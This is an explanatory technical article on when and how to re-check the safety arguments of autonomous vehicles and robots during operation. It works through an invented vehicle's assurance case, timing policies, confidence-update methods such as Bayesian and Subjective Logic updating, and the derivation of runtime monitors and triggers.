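# Continuous and triggered re-checking of safety arguments in autonomous systems

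## Safety arguments, runtime monitors and the choice of when to check

A safety argument is structured reasoning from evidence, through sub-claims, to the top claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Developers of automated vehicles, drones and mobile robots write one before the system enters service. The argument and its evidence form the safety case, often called an assurance case, which assessors examine before they approve the system. After approval, the system operates for years in streets and weather that the developers could only predict. Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* that engineers intend safety cases to be "living documents" but treat them as nearly static in conventional systems.

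Re-checking means evaluating all or part of the safety argument again while the system is in use. It requires computing time, radio messages or safety engineers' working hours. Re-checking everything continuously is therefore impossible, and someone has to decide when to check each part.

### An argument for an invented vehicle

Safety arguments are usually drawn in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines the current notation. A claim, which GSN calls a goal, is a single statement that can be true or false. Evidence, such as a test report, supports a claim directly, and GSN calls the reference to it a solution. A strategy explains how several sub-claims support the claim above them. Context fixes the conditions under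 which a claim holds, and an assumption is a statement that the argument's writers deliberately leave unsupported.

Take an automated vehicle that carries passengers around a town centre. It has cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The vehicle is invented, and so are all its figures, which are not recommended targets. Part of its argument might look like this, with indentation in place of GSN's boxes and arrows:

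- G1 (claim): The vehicle is acceptably safe for pedestrians.
  - C1 (context): The operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which the developers intend the vehicle to operate. Here: mapped town-centre streets, up to 30 mph, ordinary town traffic, no snow.
  - S1 (strategy): Argument over the three things that keep the vehicle from hitting a pedestrian.
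    - G2 (claim): The pedestrian detector misses at most 5 pedestrians per 1,000 miles.
      - Sn1 (evidence): Test-drive results, with 3 misses per 1,000 miles.
      - A1 (assumption): Pedestrians in service look and move like those in the test drives.
      - A2 (assumption): The vehicle runs the software version that the engineers tested.
      - A3 (assumption): The workshop recalibrates the cameras at least every six months.
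    - G3 (claim): The lidar works.
      - Sn2 (evidence): Bench tests and the manufacturer's failure records.
    - G4 (claim): The vehicle stays within its ODD.
      - Sn3 (evidence): Track tests of the function that stops the vehicle at the edge of the ODD.

Under SCSC's rules, G1 is established if G2, G3 and G4 are all true, but G1 may still be true if one of them is false. If the lidar fails, for example, G3 is false and G1 loses part of its support, yet the vehicle may still be safe for the moment because its cameras cover the same street. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that in safety cases generally, low-level claims may fail more often than the top claim and with milder results, because safety margins and protective mechanisms stop a local fault from causing an accident.

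Context works differently because it applies to everything beneath it. When a vehicle drives into snow, G4 becomes false, and G2 also loses its evidence because the test drives took place inside the ODD and provide no miss rate for snow.

### How an approved argument stops holding

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, point out that some predictions in a safety case are wrong from the first day, while others are right at deployment and become wrong later. The surroundings can change. If a primary school opens on the route, for example, A1 fails because many pedestrians are now shorter than any in the test drives. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe the general problem, in which the data that a learned component receives in service drift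 away from the data behind its original evidence. Parts also wear, and a camera can slip out of alignment long before its next calibration. New software makes A2 false as soon as it loads, even if the new version is better, because the test results came from the previous version.

Sometimes nothing has changed, and the true miss rate was 7 per 1,000 miles all along, but the test drives covered too few miles or the wrong streets to show it. In the slide deck *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) describe the traditional attitude to assurance, under which an argument that needs updating after operation begins must have been invalid at the start. That attitude fits the inadequate test drives, but not the school or the slipped camera, where the argument may have been sound when it was approved.

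Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, discuss a slower kind of failure called "practical drift", in which people relax one precaution after another for sensible operational reasons. In their example, an aircraft taxies itself along a runway. To get more aircraft through, operators might let it stray further from the centreline or wait longer before disengaging its vision system. No accident follows, so no one regards the change as a violation, and the risk rises above the approved level. Such drift makes re-checks hard to design because there is no single event to trigger them.

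The idea of a safety case that follows such changes goes back to Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), who coined the term "dynamic safety case" in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* and worked from an aviation example. Habli's slides, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describe their cycle of identifying uncertain points in the argument, monitoring them, analysing the data and responding. One sample rule deletes the parts of an argument that depend on low traffic density once traffic exceeds a limit. Another sends an engineer an urgent task when confidence in a claim falls too far. The notation on the same slide pairs the monitored variables with a period, so the early work already considered how often to check. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) widen the idea in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, proposing a "continuous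 assurance" that spans design, operation and later modification, though so far they have detailed only the design phase. "Continuous" here refers to the whole life of the system and does not imply a check at every sensor reading.

### Monitors, re-checks and triggers

A monitor is software or a procedure that observes the system or its surroundings during operation. The definition includes procedures because much of what can undermine a safety argument is not recorded by sensors. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy include maintenance records, bug reports and notices of changed hardware among their monitors, as well as lidar status and image measurements.

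A re-check is a fresh evaluation of one or more claims using current evidence. Monitors can run continuously without any re-check taking place, though people often confuse monitoring with re-checking. For example, the lidar can report its status many times a second while no person or program compares those reports with G3 or works out how a fault would affect G1. Similarly, in emergency braking, a monitor detects an obstacle and the vehicle stops without any evaluation of the safety argument. Laxman and colleagues make a related distinction between safety monitoring, which adapts the driving to the current risk, and safety performance monitoring, which assesses over a longer period whether the safety measures work.

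Herd and Heinemann's design includes both activities, at different speeds. They tested it in a simulator on a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. For each camera frame, a monitor computes the share of nearby cones that the detector missed and records a violation if the share exceeds a threshold. The counts from a window of frames then raise or lower confidence in the claim about the detector. The simulator supplied a complete list of the cones present, which is not available on a real road. A vehicle in service cannot count the pedestrians it failed to detect, so a monitor for G2 needs a second source, such as the lidar or people who review recordings afterwards.

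Much of this literature connects monitors to claims through safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a claim, and a violation of the threshold counts against that claim. The term comes to autonomous vehicles through the safety standard UL 4600. For G2, the quantity is missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles and the threshold is 5. Denney and Pai make the amount of exposure a separate part of the definition, as in at most one runway overrun in a million taxi operations. This affects timing because an indicator cannot be fully evaluated until the exposure has accumulated.

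Ratiu and colleagues treat a violated SPI as proof that the claim is false, which is too strict for a count this small. If the true rate is 3 misses per 1,000 miles and misses occur independently, about one in twelve stretches of 1,000 miles will still show more than 5 by chance. More importantly, they warn that a claim can be false even when its SPI is not violated, because the indicator detects only some of the ways the claim can fail.

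A trigger is the condition that starts a re-check. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the word more narrowly, for the point at which a measurement counts as evidence against the safety case. One of their triggers fires when the fleet's rate of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles is more than 10% above the rate found in testing. With the invented figures above, the threshold is 3.3, well below the 5 in G2, so the trigger can fire while the claim still holds. It starts an impact assessment, in which people work out which branches of the argument are in doubt. The assessment may end in a written rebuttal, for instance that a second sensor is still detecting the pedestrians.

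### Four policies and their costs

Four policies for timing a re-check recur in the literature.

- Continuous checking re-evaluates a claim at every new reading, which in a digital system is still a series of separate checks. Example: the vehicle re-evaluates G3 after each lidar scan.
- Fixed-interval checking, which the literature calls time-triggered, re-evaluates a claim at a constant period whatever happens. Example: the vehicle re-evaluates G4 once a second, even when parked.
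- Event-triggered checking re-evaluates a claim when a defined change or message occurs. Example: the arrival of new detector software starts a re-check of G2.
- Self-triggered checking makes each check compute the latest safe time for the next one. Example: at 30 mph the vehicle covers about 13 metres a second, so if it is 400 metres from the edge of its mapped area it cannot leave that area for almost 30 seconds, and the next position check can wait until then.

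The last example applies only to the ODD's geographic boundary. Snow can start at any moment and take even a stationary vehicle out of its ODD. One claim may therefore need two policies, and real designs mix them. Herd and Heinemann list indicators that update in windows during driving, indicators that update on events such as a major software release, and indicators that someone re-evaluates only occasionally.

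Every policy uses computation and communication to shorten the detection delay, the time between a claim becoming false and a check reporting it. An eager policy runs the monitor at every relevant event, such as a change in a variable. In *Time-triggered Runtime Verification*, Bonakdarpour, Navabpour and Fischmeister (2013) explain that this slows the monitored program and makes its behaviour harder to predict, which is a serious fault in a system with deadlines. They propose having the monitor take samples at a constant frequency instead.

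Re-checking a safety argument only when an event occurs requires something to detect the event. Control engineers met a similar difficulty in deciding when a controller should take a new measurement or send a new command. In *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018), the event-triggered controller must watch the machine constantly and may need the communication channel at any time. Self-triggered and periodic versions let engineers schedule the work in advance, but they transmit more often because a cautious estimate of how long it is safe to wait is shorter than the wait that would have been safe. According to the survey *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems* (2017), event-triggered and self-triggered control significantly reduce network traffic, but the loss or delay of any one message may then matter more.

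A separate risk is a missed violation, a period when a claim was false but no check detected it. For example, if the lidar drops out for 0.4 seconds between two checks a second apart and its status does not record the dropout, both checks pass. Checking more often would catch that dropout, but it would not help with a claim that has no working indicator. Ratiu and colleagues expect some claims to lack one because a full safety case has too many claims for engineers to give each an SPI.

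The right interval between checks also varies widely within a single argument. If the lidar completes 20 scans a second, continuous checking re-evaluates G3 every 50 milliseconds. G2 takes longer to re-check, because a vehicle that drives 50 miles a day needs 20 days to cover 1,000 miles. A fleet of 100 such vehicles covers that distance in under five hours, but the pooled figure may then hide one vehicle with a bad camera. A3 has a six-month cycle. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also expect planned reviews even when no trigger has fired, and fleet owners, service centres, manufacturers and private owners may all have to hand over records for them.

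The fast checks often depend on the slow ones. Software that re-evaluates G4 every second compares the vehicle's position with a map of permitted streets. If the town turns one of those streets into a playground, the check will still pass there until somebody revises the map.

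## What a re-check computes

Comparing the vehicle's position with a map gives a yes-or-no answer. To complete the re-check, software or people must use that answer to determine the state of a claim, work out what it means for the higher-level claims in the argument, and choose a response.

### From a reading to a response

Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, automated most of this sequence for an autonomous underwater vehicle and ran it on simulated sensor data. The obstacle sensor provides six numbers: two horizontal distances to an obstacle, the obstacle's depth and three components of its velocity. A rule attached to one piece of evidence sets the permitted range of each number, such as −50 to 50 for the distances. Every 50 milliseconds, a program runs all the rules in the argument against the latest readings. If a number is out of range, the rule fails and the program marks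 that fragment of the argument invalid. The vehicle can use the result to decide, for example, to halt. Such a rule misses wrong readings that stay within range, so a distance reading that freezes at 20 would pass every check.

The invented vehicle might handle a lidar fault in the following steps, again with invented figures:

1. The lidar returns 40,000 points from a scan.
2. A rule requires at least 60,000 points, and this is the third scan in a row below that threshold.
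3. The program sets G3, "the lidar works", to false.
4. G1, the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe for pedestrians, loses one of its three supports.
5. The vehicle slows from 30 to 15 mph, so that its cameras alone give it enough time to stop, and reports the fault to its operator.

There is no agreed rule for how a failed sub-claim affects its parent claim. In their slides, Denney and colleagues colour each claim green, orange or red. A parent is green only if all its sub-claims are green. Under their strict rule, one red sub-claim turns the parent red, so the lidar fault would turn G1 red even though the cameras still cover the street. Under their permissive rule, the parent turns red only if none of its other sub-claims is green. G2 and G4 are green here, so G1 does not turn red. It cannot be orange either, because the rule for orange excludes any red sub-claim, so G1 has no colour.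 Whoever implements these rules has to choose one, and the choice may decide whether a lidar fault stops the vehicle or only slows it.

The same slides base the response on a computed accident probability. If the probability rises but stays below the approved target, the operator improves the weakened safety measure or accepts the risk. If it rises above the target, the operator takes the system out of use.

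### True/false rules over modules written in advance

*Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) covers systems that rearrange themselves, such as factory robots that can use each other's sensors. Engineers write a separate module of the safety argument for each service and each safety property. In the paper's example, a transport robot's obstacle map depends on a distance sensor, an obstacle detector and a map generator, each with a module that guarantees a failure rate. The obstacle map's module assumes that these three guarantees hold, and guarantees a failure rate equal to the sum of the three rates.

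Suppose the three rates are 2, 3 and 1 failures per million hours and the limit for the map is 8 (invented figures). The sum is 6, so the configuration passes. If the robot switches to a neighbour's distance sensor with a rate of 5 instead of 2, software follows the links to the new module, computes a sum of 9 and rejects the configuration. Nobody has to write a new argument for the switch, and modules that do not depend on the sensor stay as they are.

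For two robots with three services each, Mirzaei and colleagues count 20 configurations, the number of ways to pick any three services out of six. If a configuration needs one service of each kind, there are only eight. Engineers could check all the configurations in advance in either case, but a realistic system may have thousands. The method assumes that the argument for each service stays valid while the robots rearrange the services. It can therefore reject a bad combination of sound services, but separate monitors are needed to detect that a service has deteriorated.

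Conditional safety certificates apply similar logic to a component or system that its developers certify in advance. Schneider and Trapp proposed them in 2013, and *ReSonAte*, by Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, lists them among earlier approaches to assurance during operation. A certificate's guarantee applies only while stated conditions hold, and the system checks those conditions in service. The invented vehicle's certificate might permit 30 mph with lidar and cameras working, 15 mph with cameras alone, and no driving otherwise. Assessors can examine all three cases before approval, and the check in service takes only a few comparisons.

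True/false rules don't show gradual decline. G2 stays true as the pedestrian detector's miss rate rises from 3 to 4.9 per 1,000 miles, then becomes false at 5.1.

### Probabilities updated by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines an earlier estimate with new observations and weights each according to how much evidence is behind it. Denney and Pai apply it to the safety measure that disengages the self-taxiing aircraft's camera-based steering when the steering goes wrong. In 32 flight tests, the measure worked 24 times and failed 8. They represent its unknown probability of success with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, defined here by the two counts. Beta(24, 8) has a mean of 24/32, or 0.75.

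Operators then relax the measure so that it acts later, and it fails in four of the next ten taxi operations. The update adds the new counts to the old ones, which gives Beta(30, 12) and a mean of 30/42, or 0.714. Denney and Pai also derive a safety performance indicator for the same measure, with a limit of two failures in ten operations. Four failures violate that limit, but the Bayesian estimate falls by less than four percentage points because the 32 earlier tests outweigh the ten new operations.

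The new estimate then goes into an accident model, in which an initiating event such as obscured runway markings leads to the aircraft leaving the side of the runway if every safety measure in between fails. Denney and Pai also raise the estimated frequency of obscured markings from 0.05 to 0.067. The probability of leaving the runway rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a factor of 1.49. Both figures are in the same risk category, so comparing only categories would not reveal the increase. If operators also delay emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000 and exceeds the approved level, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

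Denney and Pai intend this calculation for use between missions and rely on a separate risk assessment during a single taxi operation. For the invented vehicle, the calculation would suit G2, whose evidence accumulates over days or weeks, better than G3.

### Subjective Logic and the immediate penalty

A probability of 0.75 could come from 4 tests or 4,000. Subjective Logic makes the difference visible by recording how much evidence is missing. Herd and Heinemann attach an opinion to each claim, consisting of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. They calculate it from r favourable observations, s unfavourable ones and a constant W. All three parts share the denominator N = r + s + W:

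- b = r/N
- d = s/N
- u = W/N

The constant W, usually 2 for a true/false claim, controls how fast uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. With no observations, u is 1.

Before deployment, Herd and Heinemann's traffic-cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With W = 2, the denominator is 2,442, so b = 0.9558, d = 0.0434 and u = 0.0008. A large count does not prove that the test images were good, so they then add uncertainty by hand.

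In operation, the monitor forms a new opinion from every ten camera frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. If 8 of the ten frames have no violation and 2 do, the denominator is 12, and the opinion is b = 0.667, d = 0.167 and u = 0.167. Even with no violations, b is only 0.833, because ten frames are not much evidence.

The re-check then combines the window's opinion with the opinion about the claim. Simply adding the counts, as Bayes' rule would, gives 2,342 favourable and 108 unfavourable observations (leaving out the uncertainty added by hand). Belief falls only from 0.9558 to 0.9551, even though the detector has just missed half or more of the cones in a fifth of its frames.

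Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty. Their rule is

ω′ = ¬ω(SPI) ⊠ (ω(claim) ⊕ ω(SPI)),

where ω stands for an opinion and ω′ is the updated opinion about the claim. The operator ⊕ pools the evidence as above. The sign ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, which turns the window's opinion into an opinion that the indicator has been violated. The operator ⊠ then moves belief in the claim over to disbelief, in proportion to the belief in a violation, and leaves uncertainty unchanged. If the proportion is a plain multiplication, the window above moves one sixth of the belief. Belief falls from 0.955 to about 0.796, and disbelief rises from 0.044 to about 0.203.

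They depart from Bayes because a violation calls for prompt action, while a window without one is only weak evidence that all is well. Adding counts also tends to make an opinion more certain, even when the new evidence is bad. In their simulation, the detector missed several cones, probably because the cones hid one another. Belief dropped when this happened and then recovered slowly.

The 0.796 that results from the penalty is a warning level and should not be read as a 79.6% chance that the claim is true. The penalty's size depends heavily on the length of the window. If the same two violations fell in a window of 100 frames, the rule would move about 2% of the belief instead of 17%. Recovery can also be very slow. With the figures above, one clean window restores less than 0.001 of belief, although the uncertainty added by hand would speed this up. The pooling step also mixes units by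 adding counts of frames to the original counts of cones. The method assumes that successive windows are independent, but a hidden cone may stay hidden for many frames. Herd and Heinemann leave that problem to future work.

Subjective Logic does not require a penalty. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses it with Bayesian updating and addresses a different weakness, the assumption that a component has the same failure rate everywhere. It divides the ODD into situations and keeps a separate opinion for each. Suppose the invented vehicle's detector misses 2 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in most conditions but 9 on wet nights, which make up one seventh of its mileage. The overall rate is 3, which is well within G2 but does not show the higher rate on wet nights.

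In CUBICS, a new observation changes only the opinions for situations in which it may have occurred. If the system is 70% sure that it is raining, 0.7 of the observation counts towards rain and 0.3 towards dry weather. In tests on an object detector for road scenes, Herd and colleagues report that separate opinions exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single rate had hidden. However, separating the opinions leaves less evidence for each situation. Three two-way distinctions, such as rain or no rain, produce eight situations, so 1,000 miles of driving leaves an average of 125 miles for each.

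### What a verdict is worth between checks

A verdict describes the evidence available at the time of the check. For indicators that update rarely, Herd and Heinemann suggest either leaving the last opinion unchanged or discounting it so that old evidence does not dominate. They also suggest a faster monitor that checks for drift and triggers a reassessment of the slow claim. They do not settle on a discounting formula.

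One possible formula, invented here for illustration, halves both counts every month. Even at this rate, a large test campaign keeps its influence for months. After one month, the cone detector's belief is still 0.955 and its uncertainty is only 0.0016. After six months, uncertainty is about 0.05. After ten months, the equivalent of about 2.4 observations remains, belief has dropped to 0.52 and uncertainty has risen to 0.46. The ratio of belief to disbelief stays the same throughout, because ageing is not evidence that the detector has become worse.

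A true/false verdict can instead have an expiry date. A3 in the invented argument works this way, since a camera calibration is valid for six months. On a much shorter scale, Denney and colleagues give an example of evidence that is valid only if a signal has arrived in each of the last three time steps. If a signal is missing, the evidence becomes invalid, whereas a program that kept the last verdict would still report it as valid.

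How a re-check should treat evidence depends on what can change. Test results for a fixed software version may stay useful for months if the streets stay the same, while a verdict that there is no snow can become false within minutes.

### What an evaluation costs

The methods differ widely in the computation they need. ReSonAte, a method by Hartsell and colleagues, estimates collision risk from a bow-tie diagram. The diagram has threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and accidents on the right, with barriers along the paths between them. ReSonAte multiplies the frequency of each threat by the failure probability of each barrier on its path.

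As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian crosses once a minute, the driving software fails to slow down in 10% of cases, and emergency braking fails in 20%. The estimate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 collisions a minute. If the radar that emergency braking relies on breaks down, emergency braking always fails and the estimate rises to 0.1. Once the estimate passes a preset limit, the program invalidates the matching claim in the safety argument. Multiplying the rates assumes that the failures are independent, which is wrong if, for example, fog degrades two sensors at once. Across 608 simulated scenes, Hartsell and colleagues found a strong correlation between estimated and actual collisions, though the estimates were too high when they exceeded one collision a minute.

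A more computationally intensive method is probabilistic model checking, in which a program explores a model of the system's possible states and calculates the probability or expected cost of each outcome. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes ENTRUST, a method that repeats this analysis after each relevant change. ENTRUST leaves blanks in the approved argument for evidence available only while the system is operating.

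One test of ENTRUST used a simulated underwater vehicle that must take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors over that distance. When one of its three sensors slowed from four measurements a second to one, ENTRUST evaluated 147 combinations of sensors and speed. It discarded those that broke a requirement, chose the most economical of the rest and filled the blanks in the argument with the results. If the search takes more than 2 seconds, the vehicle stops and waits.

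| Source | Evaluation | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Hartsell and colleagues | One risk calculation | 0.3 ms |
| Hartsell and colleagues | Driving software's full cycle, without monitors | 24 ms |
| Hartsell and colleagues | The same cycle with monitors | 217 ms |
| Calinescu and colleagues | One configuration of the underwater vehicle | under 10 ms |
| Calinescu and colleagues | All its configurations | under 1.5 s |
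| Wei and colleagues | Argument and linked models, 109 elements | 0.1 s |
| Wei and colleagues | Argument and linked models, 5,689 elements | 4.1 s |

The risk calculation in ReSonAte takes almost no computation, but the monitors that supply its inputs make each cycle nine times as long. Much of the extra load comes from a neural network that detects unfamiliar images. At 30 mph, the hypothetical vehicle would travel nearly 3 metres during one of these longer cycles.

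In ENTRUST, re-checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. They accept the delay because changes are infrequent and the system has a safe state to fall back on. Mirzaei and colleagues object that verifying every requirement again takes too long for systems that must reconfigure quickly. Both positions are reasonable for the systems concerned. In 1.5 seconds, the underwater vehicle covers about 5 metres at its working speed, while a car at 30 mph covers 20 metres and may have nowhere safe to stop. Saving recent results and verifying likely configurations in advance can reduce the time. In earlier work on a similar vehicle, these techniques cut the average by more than a factor of ten in many scenarios.

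Wei and colleagues' figures show why a vehicle should avoid re-evaluating its whole argument. Their prototype runs its rules every 50 milliseconds, but evaluating even the smallest set of models took twice that long on the development tool, and the largest set from their real projects took about 80 times as long. Evaluation averaged somewhat under a millisecond per element. If that rate held on the vehicle, re-evaluating a ten-element path from a failed sensor to the top claim would take less than 10 milliseconds.

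The invented vehicle therefore needs to re-evaluate only G3 and G1 after a lidar fault. Snow requires more work because it takes the vehicle outside context C1, so the re-check has to go down through the branches as well as up.

### Updating confidence or rewriting the argument

Lowering confidence in G2 does not change the text of the argument that the assessors approved. Researchers disagree about whether operational experience should also change the argument's claims, assumptions and strategies.

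Denney and colleagues start from the traditional view that frequent updates reflect badly on the original argument. They prefer to update the risk model and check whether the system is still within its approved level of risk. The taxiing example gives a practical reason for this. When operators delay disengaging the camera-based steering, Denney and Pai insist that the metric must still count failures by the original requirement. If the requirement changed along with the practice, some of the four failures could be counted as successes, and nobody would notice the drift. However, the slides also list updates to the assurance case as current work and include plans to change the argument in response to observations.

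Abeywickrama and colleagues want safety arguments to evolve as the system does. In their framework, a claim reopens when confidence in it falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. Each claim has a tag that estimates how much effort new evidence would take, so tools can repeat the easy analyses while people handle the demanding or high-stakes ones. So far, their software regenerates parts of an argument only during design, when verification results change.

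Wei and colleagues likewise call for "living" arguments that change with little human intervention, because robots increasingly adapt and connect to other systems while in use. They also offer some evidence that better tools make revision faster. One engineer took 505 minutes to develop a power supply unit and its argument by hand, while another took 87 minutes with Wei and colleagues' tool. Only one engineer used each method, so part of the difference may be due to the individuals. The objection that a changing argument can conceal drift still applies, however quickly the argument is revised.

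ENTRUST and the modular safety cases offer a workable compromise in which people write and approve the reasoning in advance, and software fills in the evidence or selects the modules that match the current configuration. Neither method can produce new reasoning for a situation its designers did not foresee. If a primary school opens on the invented vehicle's route, software can reduce confidence in G2 and slow the vehicle down. But assumption A1, that pedestrians look and move like those in the test drives, will still be false, and more counting will not change that. Engineers have to test the detector on children and write a new assumption, which the assessors who approved the old one have to examine.

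## Deriving triggers from the safety argument

That work begins only when someone learns that the school has opened. The invented vehicle has no sensor for new schools, so A1 could stay false for months. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy criticise developers for monitoring whatever data is available, or for choosing monitors by engineering judgement alone. They instead derive monitors from the safety argument by working out, before deployment, what could defeat each part of it.

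### From a claim to a trigger

Their method relies on dialectic argument, which sets out the case against a claim alongside the case for it. Engineers work through the argument as follows:

1. Take one element, such as a claim, a piece of evidence, a context or an assumption.
2. Ask whether any foreseeable event in operation could defeat it. Write each answer as a challenge claim, a statement that would become true if the event happened.
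3. Name the counter-evidence that would support the challenge.
4. Choose a monitor that would reveal the counter-evidence, a criterion for judging what the monitor finds, and a trigger, the point at which the finding counts against the argument.

Assumption A2, for example, is that the vehicle runs the software version the engineers tested. The challenge claim is that someone has changed the detector software since the tests, and the counter-evidence is an update record. The monitor reads the version number, the criterion is a change in that number, and the trigger is an unapproved version.

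The result is an "operational dialectic argument", which is the original argument with its hypothetical challenges attached. Every monitor is linked to the element it protects, so an assessor can find the elements that have no challenge and ask why.

The method requires engineers to look for flaws in an argument that they may have written themselves. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) cites earlier researchers who recommend countering confirmation bias with a systematic search for defeaters, meaning anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording each defeater, with fields for the event that causes it, its frequency, the reviewers' expertise, the monitoring and the remaining risk.

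### Different triggers need different timing

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list nine triggers for a road vehicle's object detector. They don't assign timing policies, but the triggers need different ones. The table matches five of the triggers to the invented argument, with a suggested policy for each.

| Element | Monitor | Trigger | Suitable timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| G2, miss rate | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Rate per 1,000 miles more than 10% above the test result | Fixed intervals, long enough to accumulate mileage |
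| A1, pedestrians as in the test drives | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the test distribution | Continuous |
| A2, tested software | Software version | Unapproved version running | Event-triggered, when software loads |
| A3, camera calibration | Time since last calibration | More than six months | Self-triggered, because each calibration fixes the next date |
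| G3, lidar works | Lidar output | No output reaches the detector | Continuous, with a time limit on silence |

The 10% margin on the miss rate suits a detector that, like the invented one, did much better in testing than required. When such a detector's miss rate rises 10% above its test result, it still meets its requirement, but the increase suggests that the tests no longer represent conditions on the road. If the test result had been 4.8 instead of 3, the trigger would be 5.28, and G2 could be false before the trigger fired.

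The calibration trigger has a similar weakness. It fires when the six months have passed, by which time A3 is already false. A reminder at five months would give the workshop time to act.

The image monitor would probably not detect the school, because images of children on a sunny pavement have ordinary light levels, surfaces and colours. To detect the change, the engineers would have to monitor the height of pedestrians, and they would do that only if they had already thought of children as a possible challenge.

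### After a trigger fires

Suppose the invented fleet drives 50,000 miles and records 170 missed pedestrians, or 3.4 per 1,000 miles. This is above the 3.3 threshold, so the trigger fires and an impact assessment begins. (Whether so small an excess could be chance is a statistical question.)

The engineers review at least every branch of the argument that refers to the trigger. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest considering whether the surroundings differ from those in the tests, whether one or more components are performing badly, or whether someone defined the trigger incorrectly. The engineers also find out whether the problem affects the whole fleet or only part of it, such as the vehicles in one region.

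In this case, they sort the misses by street. Forty occurred in the 2,000 miles driven near the new school, a rate of 20 per 1,000 miles. The other 130 occurred in 48,000 miles, a rate of 2.7, which is better than the test result. The fleet as a whole still satisfies G2, but the miss rate near the school is four times the limit.

Next, the engineers look for a rebuttal. They might show that the lidar detected all 40 pedestrians in time for the vehicle to stop. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would also accept rebuttals based on an absence of significant incidents, or on unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. An absence of incidents is weak support, because collisions are rare even when the risk has risen. The lidar rebuttal is stronger because engineers can check it against recordings, and later reviewers can do the same if it is added to the argument.

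If there is no rebuttal, the operator has to act, and might keep vehicles away from the school or limit them to 15 mph there. The engineers write the restriction into the top level of the argument, so C1 would exclude the street until they have tested and approved an improved detector. If the misses had been spread across the town without a known cause, the operator might have to ground the fleet.

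A trigger low in the argument can have wide effects. If a camera drifts out of alignment faster than its designers assumed, engineers must review every claim that depends on that camera, including claims in other branches. They may still find a simple rebuttal, for example that the vehicle can recalibrate the camera automatically and more often.

### Triggers from accident models

Engineers can also work backwards from the accident they want to prevent. Denney and Pai start with a target, such as one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations, and divide it among the events and barriers in a bow-tie diagram. They also set indicators on the barriers, because an operator who used only the target as a trigger would have to wait for an accident.

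They based the limit of two failures in ten operations on test results for the measure that disengages the camera-based steering. The measure succeeded in 75% of tests, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. To be conservative, they look for performance one standard deviation better, about 82.5%, which they convert to at least eight successes in ten.

They also propose a trigger for practical drift. After each update of the risk estimate, software divides the current accident probability by the approved probability. The slope of a line fitted through successive ratios shows whether risk is rising and how fast, so a steady upward slope can trigger a re-check.

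Hartsell and colleagues' ReSonAte applies a bow-tie diagram while the vehicle is moving. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes ReSonAte's lookup tables, which give the frequency of each threat and the success rate of each barrier for particular sensor failures, anomaly-detector outputs and environmental conditions. If the resulting collision rate is λ, the probability of a collision within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt). In the earlier invented example, a radar failure raised the rate from 0.02 to 0.1 collisions a minute. The probability of a collision in the next minute therefore rises from 2% to 9.5%, and a trigger set at 5% would fire.

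Bow-tie diagrams are less suited to accidents in which components give each other wrong or late information. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe interactions between components. They start from a loss, such as a collision, and trace it back to the hazard, the unsafe control actions behind the hazard and the possible causes of each action. They then write a monitor for each cause.

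In their example, a car's emergency braking controller applies the brakes while its speed controller keeps accelerating. The braking controller normally sends a status signal that tells the speed controller to release the throttle. Three faults could prevent this, and each has its own monitor:

- The speed controller ignores the signal. The monitor requires the throttle to be released whenever the signal reports braking.
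- The signal arrives late. The monitor limits the time between messages.
- The braking controller doesn't update the signal. The monitor requires the signal to report braking whenever the car decelerates sharply.

### Triggers that fail with the system

Gautham and colleagues introduced a fault in the status signal at the braking controller of a simulated car. The car braked and accelerated at the same time, and after four seconds its distance to the object ahead had fallen to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The monitor at the speed controller missed the fault because its rule applied only when the signal reported braking. The network monitor missed it because the messages arrived on time. Only the monitor that compared the signal with the car's actual deceleration detected the fault, well before the distance became unsafe.

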